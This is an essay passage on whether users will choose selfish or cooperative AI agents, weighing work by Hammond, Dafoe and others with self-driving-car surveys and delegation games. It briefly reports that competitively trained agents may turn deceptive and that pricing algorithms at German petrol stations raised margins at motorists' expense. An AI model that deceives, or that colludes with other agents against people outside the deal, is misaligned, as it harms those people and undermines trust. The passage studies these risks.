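People who expect self-serving agents to prevail argue that effort and concern for reputation now restrain selfishness. Someone who wants to hold five restaurant tables, for example, has to make five phone calls and then four embarrassing ones to cancel. Many people never try, and those who do may get a bad reputation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that assistants will give large numbers of users a powerful way to act on self-interest without the norms and concern for reputation that usually curb it. Solving a collective problem often takes a critical mass of people who cooperate, so a sizeable minority with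 selfish assistants could spoil an arrangement that works now. Hammond and colleagues add that agents trained or selected to beat others may become more aggressive or deceptive.

The car result strengthens this case by suggesting that users may choose selfish agents even if they think considerate ones are morally right. People approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but are less willing to buy them. That gap is much more consistent across studies than the preference for the self-protective car.

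### The case against step 5

Dafoe and colleagues start from what people gain by cooperating. If one player in a prisoner's dilemma can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other has a selfish reason to cooperate. People find such commitments hard to make, and much of commercial law exists to help them. An AI agent might make them more easily if others could check how it will behave. A purely self-interested owner could then want an agent that keeps its commitments, because nobody would make a deal with one that didn't. A car's crash rule doesn't help its owner make deals, because pedestrians never agree to anything with the car.

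On this view, people can choose a loyal agent without choosing against others. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates the problem of getting agents to pursue their principals' aims from that of getting the agents to cooperate. Two self-driving cars can each serve their passengers faithfully but leave both stuck in traffic by taking the same fast road. Everyone would gain if the cars coordinated better, and each car could still serve its own passenger just as faithfully.

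Dafoe and colleagues also propose, as a hypothesis for research, that large and widespread improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall. They think so partly because improvements in the ability to threaten or deceive largely cancel out when everybody has them, while improvements in cooperation add up. But they acknowledge that the same skills can serve both cooperation and coercion, since an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat.

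Their argument works best for people who are party to a deal and can walk away from it. It is much weaker for outsiders, because two agents can cooperate at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, the algorithms raised profit margins by 28%. The station owners may not have known why their margins rose, but they had little reason to switch the software off. The motorists had no agent in the negotiation, which put them in much the same position as the pedestrians in the car surveys.
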